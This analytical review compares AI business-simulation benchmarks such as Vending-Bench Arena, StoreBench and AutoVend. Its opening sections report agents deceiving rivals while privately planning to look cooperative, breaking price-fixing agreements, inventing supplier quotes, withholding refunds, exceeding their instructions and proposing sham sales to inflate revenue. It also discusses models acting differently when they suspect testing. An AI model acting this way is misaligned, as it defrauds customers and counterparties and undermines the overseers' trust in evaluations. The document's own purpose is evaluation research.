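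Opus 5 then offered a truce. In its private reasoning, it planned to appear cooperative while still undercutting the others on its most profitable products. Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. In one case, Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and said nothing for a week, while Kimi K3 faced low prices from both rivals. In the earlier example, seven days of unnoticed undercutting would bring in about $178 more than keeping the agreement.

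The number of broken price agreements does not measure harm to customers. Price-fixing harms customers by keeping prices high, so an agent that breaks an agreement deceives its rivals but charges its customers less. An agent that joined one agreement and kept it all year would have no broken agreements, yet it could cost customers more than Opus 5 did.

Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It invented competing quotes when it bargained with suppliers. It mostly ignored customers' complaints but, unlike Opus 4.6, didn't promise refunds and then withhold them.

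Nobody in the simulation stopped the lying, unpaid refunds or price-fixing, and management never acted on a report. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every message to management received the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon".

Later models, including Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, were also dishonest with suppliers in their solo runs.

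### What Opus 5 earned, and what refunds cost

Opus 5's average balance of $11,182 comes from five solo runs in Vending-Bench 2, where it had no rivals, so price-fixing and broken truces cannot have contributed to it. TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both wrongly attribute the figure to the competitive test, Arena, where Opus 5 earned less and came second.

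| Model | Balance in the July Arena contest | Broken agreements, all runs | Refunds paid, six Arena runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About $7,400 | 2 | $655 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About $7,000 | 11 | $8.54 |
| Kimi K3 | About $3,200 | 1 | Not reported |

TechRepublic, the source of the refund figures, says that GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 "and still won". TechFeed's balances also put it first. Its refunds averaged about $109 a run, or 1.5 per cent of a $7,400 balance. If the balances are typical of the six runs, Opus 5 would have finished only about $108 lower had it paid as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, so refusing refunds saved it very little compared with the total.

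An earlier pair of models gave a similar result. In Arena runs with hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and Opus 4.7 refunded none. GPT-5.5 also quoted real prices to suppliers, while Opus 4.7 quoted made-up ones. GPT-5.5 still made more money.

These results show that an agent can pay refunds and win. They don't show that an agent can be honest in all its dealings without losing profit, because GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor and immediately broke it, and GPT-5.5 took part in some cartels in its earlier runs. The models also differ in stocking, pricing and bargaining skill, so a tester would have to run the same model with and without the dishonest tactics to measure how honesty affects profit.

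*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* observes that Claude models have often combined high earnings with the most misconduct. The GPT results make it doubtful that one causes the other. So do the results of Fable 5, which started every cartel in its five Arena runs and came last. The article also finds misconduct more pronounced in Arena than in solo runs. This is partly because a solo agent has nobody to collude with.

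### Playing a game or running a business

Many of these models wrote that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If an agent believes nobody real is involved, lying to a supplier may be more like bluffing at cards than like fraud, and it might behave honestly in a real shop.

According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, answers that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably do the same. An agent that behaves badly only in simulations becomes dangerous if it mistakes a real business for a simulation. A real vending business and a simulated one can look almost identical to an agent that deals with both through emails and account balances.

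There is some evidence that models can tell evaluations from real use. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 adept at this, though not always open about it. A model can be good at making the distinction without being reliable. Transcripts are also hard to interpret, because an agent that never mentions a simulation may still suspect that it is in one.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested also weakens the evidence for its good conduct. If a model lies in Arena because it thinks the customers are invented, it might behave well in a safety test because it thinks it is being evaluated. A developer who discounts the Arena result for this reason cannot take the safety test result at face value.

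People also disagree about what a good agent should do when it is certain that it is in a simulation. Honest people lie in games such as Diplomacy, but those players have all agreed to rules that reward deception. The vending agents' instructions never mention deception, though they do tell the agent to "do what it takes to maximize profits". That only partly excuses the agent, because a human manager given that instruction by an employer would not usually take it as permission to cheat customers.

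The game defence is also less convincing because Fable 5 had already called price-fixing wrong "even in a simulation" before it considered an agreement.

### Anthropic's own assessments

Anthropic included Andon Labs' findings on Opus 4.6 in its system card. It noted that the prompt invited single-minded optimisation unusually directly, but said it wasn't sure how much this had contributed to the model's behaviour. It advised developers to be more careful with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when telling it to maximise one narrow measure. The company did not expect prompts of this kind to lead to much more extreme deliberate misuse.

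Anthropic objected that Andon Labs had tested only an earlier version of Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own tests, the final model behaved more considerately, and Anthropic expected this to carry over to Arena at least modestly.

The two companies' assessments differed more on the next models. Andon Labs saw Fable 5 as a step back, but Anthropic found Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, about as aligned as Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested, which it did not always state. Anthropic then described Opus 5 as its "most aligned model to date" on an automated behavioural audit, days before reports of the 11 broken agreements appeared.

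Both companies can be right about Opus 5, because they tested it under different conditions. The audit covers many kinds of situation, and the average can improve while behaviour in one kind gets worse. In Arena, the model pursues a profit target against rivals for a whole year with almost no oversight. The transcripts are stronger evidence than either company's summary, because both companies have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells the models, and Andon Labs sells tests that catch what standard audits miss.

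Anthropic's later assessment of Mythos 5.1 is closer to Andon Labs's reports. Anthropic found the model less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors and more willing to follow instructions to lie.

### Adding penalties and reputation

If dishonesty could lose agents money, a profit score would show whether they weigh the risks as a competent owner would. A small drop in future sales would be enough to make ignoring refund requests unprofitable. Suppose a machine earns $20 a day, and each ignored complaint reduces its profit by 5 per cent for ten days. Ignoring a request for a $3.50 refund then costs $10. The star ratings in MerchantBench already work broadly this way.

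Deterring cartels is harder, because a fine has to make up for the times when the agent isn't caught. In the earlier example, 100 days of price-fixing earn each machine $1,280 more than a price war would. If the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, the fine has to be $6,400 to cancel the average gain. Kimi K3 had only about $3,200 at the end of its year, and if an agent could lose no more than that, the chance of discovery would have to be at least 40 per cent.

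Reputation among rivals works only if agents can't escape their record by changing identity. Most sellers in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* planned to do exactly that. Arena's pseudonyms would therefore have to stay the same throughout a run, and preferably across runs, so that a rival could refuse to deal with an agent that broke its word last year.

Penalties would make the simulation a better test of business judgment, but they would make the agent's values harder to infer. An agent that refuses to collude only because it fears a fine, as Opus 4.8 seemed to, would look the same as one that objects to collusion. To tell the two apart, testers could keep the harm to customers the same and vary only the chance of discovery. If an agent withholds refunds when complaints are private and pays them when complaints are public, it is responding to the risk of being caught. This would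 also directly test Andon Labs' suggestion about Fable 5.

Testers could check whether the agents misbehave because they think their employer wants them to by adding an instruction that forbids false claims, price agreements and the refusal of valid refunds. An agent that still lied to suppliers would not just be following its instructions. Such instructions have had mixed results in other tests. In a benchmark cited by TechRepublic, a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested, but instructions in BAITBENCH hardly reduced cheating.

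## Agents compared with simple rules, people and real shops

In AutoVend, the simulation of twenty vending machines, Claude Sonnet 5.5 turned 40,000 yuan into 103,000 in 180 days. That looks like a good result, but a fixed set of rules with no AI in it finished with 211,000. A final balance depends on the starting cash, the number of customers and the costs that the designers chose, so on its own it is weak evidence of an agent's skill. Each possible comparison adds something different:

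| Comparison | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted baseline | How much the simulator pays for routine work | Depends on how good the script is |
| People | Whether the task is hard for humans too | Few participants, who need a different interface |
| Oracle, a policy that sees hidden numbers | A rough idea of the profit available | No real owner has that information |
| Scores for separate skills | Where the agent gains or loses | Skills may not add up to profit |
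| Real business | Whether the skill carries over | Slow, costly and hard to repeat |

### A stock rule that beats four of five models

Shi and colleagues built AutoVend's rule-based policy from textbook stock control. It refills each machine once a week to a target that balances lost sales against waste. If a missed sale costs ¥4 in lost profit and an unsold unit costs ¥1 in storage and spoilage, one more unit is worth stocking when its chance of selling is at least 20 per cent. The policy would then stock enough to meet demand in 80 per cent of weeks, or about 35 units of a product that sells 30 a week on average with a standard deviation of 6.

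The policy estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales and accounts for goods already on order. It chooses products by their past sales and sets prices by making small changes and checking the effect on gross profit. It uses only information that the agents can also see.

GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 309,000 yuan, a gain 58 per cent larger than the rule's, and all three of its runs beat the rule. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000 yuan, and none of their twelve runs beat the rule.

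The transcripts suggest that the weaker agents lost money by handling routine work inconsistently. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash once paid the 35-yuan visit fee to add four units to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit. Weekly visits to all 20 machines cost about 18,000 yuan over the run, while visits every working day would cost almost 90,000. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that hadn't sold for a month, when 2,158 were already in the warehouse. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning.

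The final balance leaves out the cost of running the model. Based on the published efficiency figures, a run costs about $240 with GPT-6.1 Sol and about $3 with DeepSeek. GPT-6.1 Sol's lead of 98,000 yuan would easily cover its running cost. The other four models earned less than a free script, even before subtracting their running costs.

A policy that does nothing is also a useful baseline. In *CoffeeBench*, the tested model runs a coffee roaster for 90 days. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost $210, while a roaster that only waited lost $2,806. A rule-based roaster earned $3,163, more than three of the eight models, although its results varied too much between runs to rank it precisely. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 and GPT-6 Astra $14,369, far ahead of the rest. Sonnet 5.5 also ran the other five firms, so it traded with copies of itself when it ran the roaster.

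### Experts and rules of thumb in StoreBench

StoreBench, the simulated clothing store, has 11 short tasks of 30 to 45 days. Raghuvanshi and colleagues set the pass mark for each task about halfway between the scores of the two best honest scripts.

| | Average score | Runs passed | Money part of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-triage (rules of thumb) | 0.764 | 97% | Not reported |
| Human experts | 0.708 | 39% | 0.599 |
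| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.700 | 49% | 0.614 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.668 | 36% | 0.573 |
| Checklist script | 0.638 | 12% | Not reported |
| Fable 5 | 0.629 | 29% | 0.520 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.587 | 20% | 0.465 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.552 | 15% | 0.440 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.538 | 19% | 0.398 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.387 | 8% | 0.226 |

The best models are further behind the scripts in trading than in average score. The money part of the score is 0 for a store where nobody acts and 1 for the best scripted policy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the human experts each scored only about 0.6 on it. They made up some of the difference through service. The experts shipped 96 per cent of orders on time and dealt with 93 per cent of returns.

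The experts' lead of 0.008 over DeepSeek-V4-Pro is too small to show that they did better. Their 33 results had a standard deviation of 0.16, which gives a standard error of about 0.03. The study also favoured them in several ways. The human average uses one selected result per task and seed, from eleven people whose experience nobody verified, while each model's score averages three unselected attempts. Later assignments went mostly to participants who had already done well, and one person supplied ten of the 33 results. The written briefing contained advice similar to smart-triage's rules. In two cases, the researchers replaced a first result with a coached retry. Counting only the earliest completed attempts lowers the human average to 0.656, below both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Opus 4.8.

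The interface may have held the experts back, since they worked through forms based on the agents' tools instead of normal shop software.

Models did far better on a separate task lasting a full year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all scored between 0.96 and 0.98, and Muse Spark 1.2 rose to 0.862. Smart-triage stayed at 0.764. But the year had no scripted shocks, and the researchers also changed the harness, the program that passes tool results to the model and manages its memory. The short tasks used goose, which never condensed the history. The full-year task used Claude Code, which condensed it and gave the models more room to reason. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the longer run and how much from the harness.

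Scores near the top are also hard to interpret as business success. The money part of the score is capped at 1, so an agent that earned twice as much as the best script would get no extra credit. If smart-triage was that script, it scored 0.7 for money and about 0.06 for everything else. The models' lead over it would then come entirely from prompt shipping, returns and attendance.

Two models had problems that did not appear in the short tasks. In four of nine attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash acted as if a background program were running the store and waited for it. GPT-5.6 Sol once declared the job finished on day 185.

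### What practice in the simulator improved

Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on five tasks of 7 to 15 days and tested it on the 11 longer tasks. Its average score rose from 0.136 to 0.373, and the share of runs that ended with a profit rose from 3 to 72 per cent. The trained model still scored below the checklist script on every task and passed only 3 of 99 runs.

The agent learned mainly to ship orders and handle returns, and it placed fewer purchase orders than before. About two-thirds of its improvement still came from the money part of the score, because shipping an order brings in revenue and avoids a fine. It also learned to get further through each task before reaching the 150-turn limit, which helps in the test but has little to do with running a shop.

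The new tasks had different events and lengths but the same products, customers and sales history, so the result is evidence that practice carries over to new situations in one simulated store. It is not evidence that practice carries over to another store. Training made the model slightly worse at rebuilding a shop from nothing.

### Three beginners and a much larger gap

In the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average of $2,218 beat the one human player's $844, but its worst run did not.

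People did much better than models in MerchantBench, which simulates an online shop that holds no stock. Shi and colleagues asked three people with no experience of online selling to run a store for a simulated year, which took each of them five days. The researchers tested eight models in two harnesses, the minimal ReAct and Hermes, which adds tools for planning, memory and writing code.

| | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Orders | Profit margin | Tool calls |
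|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217.6 | 9,442 | 35.3% | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59.5 | 1,929 | 46.9% | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52.9 | 3,251 | 40.2% | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40.9 | 996 | 51.3% | 7,257 |
| Rule-based | 24.5 | 1,605 | 40.3% | 3,236 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | 20.7 | 925 | 44.5% | 815 |

The best model setup reached 27 per cent of the human average. The people had lower margins but almost five times as many orders. As their cash grew, they moved to more expensive goods. They also adjusted their products to the season. In June their average product had more demand than 56 per cent of the catalogue, rising to above 80 per cent in December and January.

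Several models did less and less as the year went on, which explains part of the gap. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its store could not recover, and it took no action in most of the remaining decision periods. But GPT-5.6 Sol under ReAct made almost as many tool calls as the people did and still earned less than a fifth as much.

Three people are too few to measure human skill, and people, like agents, can tailor their choices to a simulator. In MerchantBench's order formula, similar products don't take sales from one another. If the participants filled their 50 listings with close variants of the same bestsellers, they would lose some of their lead in a real market.

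Ten of the 16 model setups beat the scripted baseline, but it was weaker here than in AutoVend, so beating it is less impressive. The script replaced any product that had sold nothing for a week, using keywords from the daily market report, and had no method for predicting demand comparable to AutoVend's. Changing the harness mattered as much as changing the model. Qwen3.7-Max earned nearly three times as much under Hermes as under ReAct, which moved it from below the baseline to first place.

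### An oracle that knows the suppliers' quality

In RetailBench, Zhang and colleagues compare models with an oracle, a fixed policy that has access to each supplier's quality and the effect of each news story, both of which are hidden from the models. The oracle buys from the best-quality supplier, charges the price that earned the most in the past and keeps about six days of stock. It finished with a net worth of 131,510, compared with 24,351 for GPT-5.5, the best model.

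Every store began with 30,000 and paid rent of 600 a day, or 108,000 over the 180-day run. Before rent, GPT-5.5 earned about 102,000, almost half the oracle's roughly 210,000. After rent, its final balance was less than a fifth of the oracle's, and it had lost money overall. Of the seven models, only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept the store open for the full run. The researchers report each model's best run, so these figures overstate typical performance.

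An oracle's lead over the agents reflects both better information and better decisions. Testers could separate the two by running the oracle's policy without the hidden numbers, so that it had to estimate quality from returns and reviews as the agents do. Zhang and colleagues' records suggest that decisions matter a good deal. Models bought from the best-quality supplier 21.5 per cent of the time, hardly more than the 20 per cent expected from choosing at random among five, and from the cheapest 55.6 per cent of the time. They also acted on fewer than eight products a day, compared with 38 for the oracle.

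The oracle isn't a ceiling either. Its designers chose its rules by hand, and a better policy could beat it.

### Skills, decisions and profit

E-Commerce Bench's profit ranking includes no scripted agents or people, though the benchmark also scores skills separately. GPT-5.6 Sol came first, turning ¥100,000 into an average of ¥1,431,000, followed by Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview. Three of the 18 models finished with less than they started with, including Qwen3.5-Plus, which had about ¥1,100 left.

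GPT-5.5's average of ¥702,000 includes two runs that went bankrupt on day 17, before any sales money had reached its account. If those runs left it with almost nothing, the other three averaged about ¥1.2 million, not far behind GPT-5.6 Sol. An owner choosing between the two models would care about the bankruptcies as much as the average.

The next table shows the rank correlation between each skill and final assets, calculated from Fan and colleagues' published averages for 18 models. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

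| Skill | Measure | Correlation with profit |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Share of the price range captured | 0.68 |
| Solvency | Share of peak assets later lost | 0.54 |
| Avoiding fraud | Share of spending on fraudulent suppliers | 0.40 |
| Learning | Overpayment on repeat orders | 0.30 |
| Limiting returns | Returns caused by high prices | 0.28 |

With 18 models, a correlation below about 0.47 could easily be chance. Models that bargained well tended to earn more, although the best bargainer finished eighth. The link between solvency and earnings is partly automatic, because a bankrupt agent loses its assets. The other three skills predict profit poorly, and the leading model did badly on two of them. Some apparent faults may be sensible choices. For example, the two highest earners kept less cash than the other models that never went bankrupt, probably because they had spent it on stock.

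Business Arena, the cross-border wholesale shop, traces gains and losses to individual actions. For example, it could break a $10,000 profit into $14,000 gained from good sourcing and $4,000 lost to late price changes. This breakdown is more useful to a developer than a low score for pricing.

Dividing profit among decisions is not always possible, however. In the Red Bull example, the agent switches to a supplier that charges $1.50 instead of $1.95 and raises its own price from $3.00 to $3.30. Together the changes add $2.34 a day to profit. If the price change comes first, it adds 18 cents and the switch adds the rest. If the switch comes first, the same price change reduces profit by 36 cents. Dividing the profit between them therefore requires assuming an order or averaging over both.

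Pan and colleagues also wrote a set of complete trading strategies that use only public information. The best one keeps updating its estimates of demand and uses them to set prices, advertising and orders. It earned more than twice as much as the best of the 15 models. Average final net worth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488 across the models, and just over half of all model runs lost money. The strategy had no information that the agents lacked, but its designers' knowledge of the market they had built might explain its lead.

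### Different winners in different simulators

If these tests all measured the same business judgment, they should rank the same models in roughly the same order. Three models appear in StoreBench, E-Commerce Bench and MerchantBench:

| Model | StoreBench, short tasks | E-Commerce Bench | MerchantBench, average of both harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.700 | ¥190,000 | ¥11,600 |
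| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.668 | ¥498,000 | ¥33,700 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.538 | ¥1,431,000 | ¥46,900 |

The order in StoreBench is the exact reverse of the order in the other two tests. Newer models show a similar reversal. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned more than six times as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in CoffeeBench but finished behind it in AutoVend.

The rankings may differ for reasons other than exploits. StoreBench gives credit for service but none for growth beyond what the best script achieves, whereas the other two tests reward growth without limit. The harnesses differ, and Fan and colleagues tested a preview version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A model that runs a clothing shop well might also do badly at wholesale. Still, nobody could use one of these rankings to choose a model for a real shop with much confidence.

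### Real customers

The best-known real test is Anthropic's Project Vend. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with Andon Labs doing the physical work. The shop lost money. Employees haggled with Claude over the office chat system and persuaded it to give them discount codes and free goods. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for about $15, Claude did not take up the offer.

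Simulated results from the same year would not have predicted this, or the lack of meaningful profit from Andon Labs' real machines. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than quadrupled its starting $500 on average. The real shops tested whether an agent could refuse a customer's request, but the simulator did not, because its customers made no requests.

Anthropic's shop later became profitable, but the company had changed the model, the tools, the procedures and the products, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change. People also kept finding ways to mislead these agents. In late 2025, journalists at The Wall Street Journal used forged board documents to persuade the agents running a similar machine in their newsroom to give goods away.

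Office staff who enjoy tricking an AI aren't typical customers, so these shops may exaggerate the problem. A fairer test would give several models comparable real sites and check whether the models ranked in the same order as in the simulator. AutoVend's sales records came from a company with 99 machines. An operator of that size could randomly split its machines into four groups, two run by different agents, one by the stock rule and one by its usual staff, then compare profits after some months.

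### Changing the simulator

A cheaper check is to change the simulator and see which agents stay ahead. GPT-6.1 Sol kept AutoVend's shelves 89 per cent full, compared with 65 per cent for the rule. In AutoVend, fuller machines attract more customers, and the designers chose the strength of that effect. Rerunning the test with the effect halved, and then removed, would show how much of GPT-6.1 Sol's 58 per cent lead depends on it. Each version must also include the rule, because a change that makes the whole market poorer would lower every balance.

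Replacing the demand formula is a harder test than changing its numbers. Suppose an agent learned to charge three times the wholesale cost in the constant-elasticity market and kept doing so in the straight-line one. With a wholesale cost of $0.40, it would earn $7.68 a day from the drink instead of $9.68. An agent that tried a few prices first could avoid most of this loss.

So far, researchers have changed much less than this. Shi and colleagues ran all of AutoVend's models in one fixed world and recommend testing them under varied conditions. StoreBench varies the events and random seeds. Pan and colleagues compare intended behaviour in Business Arena with neglect and deliberate misuse of particular mechanisms, to check that shortcuts bring no advantage. That can catch exploits the designers thought of, but it leaves the market itself unchanged.

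Suppliers and rivals are the easiest part of a test to replace with unfamiliar ones. CoffeeBench also ran its test with a different model in charge of the other firms, and with the tested model running a farm or a shop instead of a roaster. In a separate experiment, it gave two rival roasters a revenue target and changed the model running one of them. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could report higher sales. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time, while other rivals often accepted. The scheme produced revenue with one partner and none with another.
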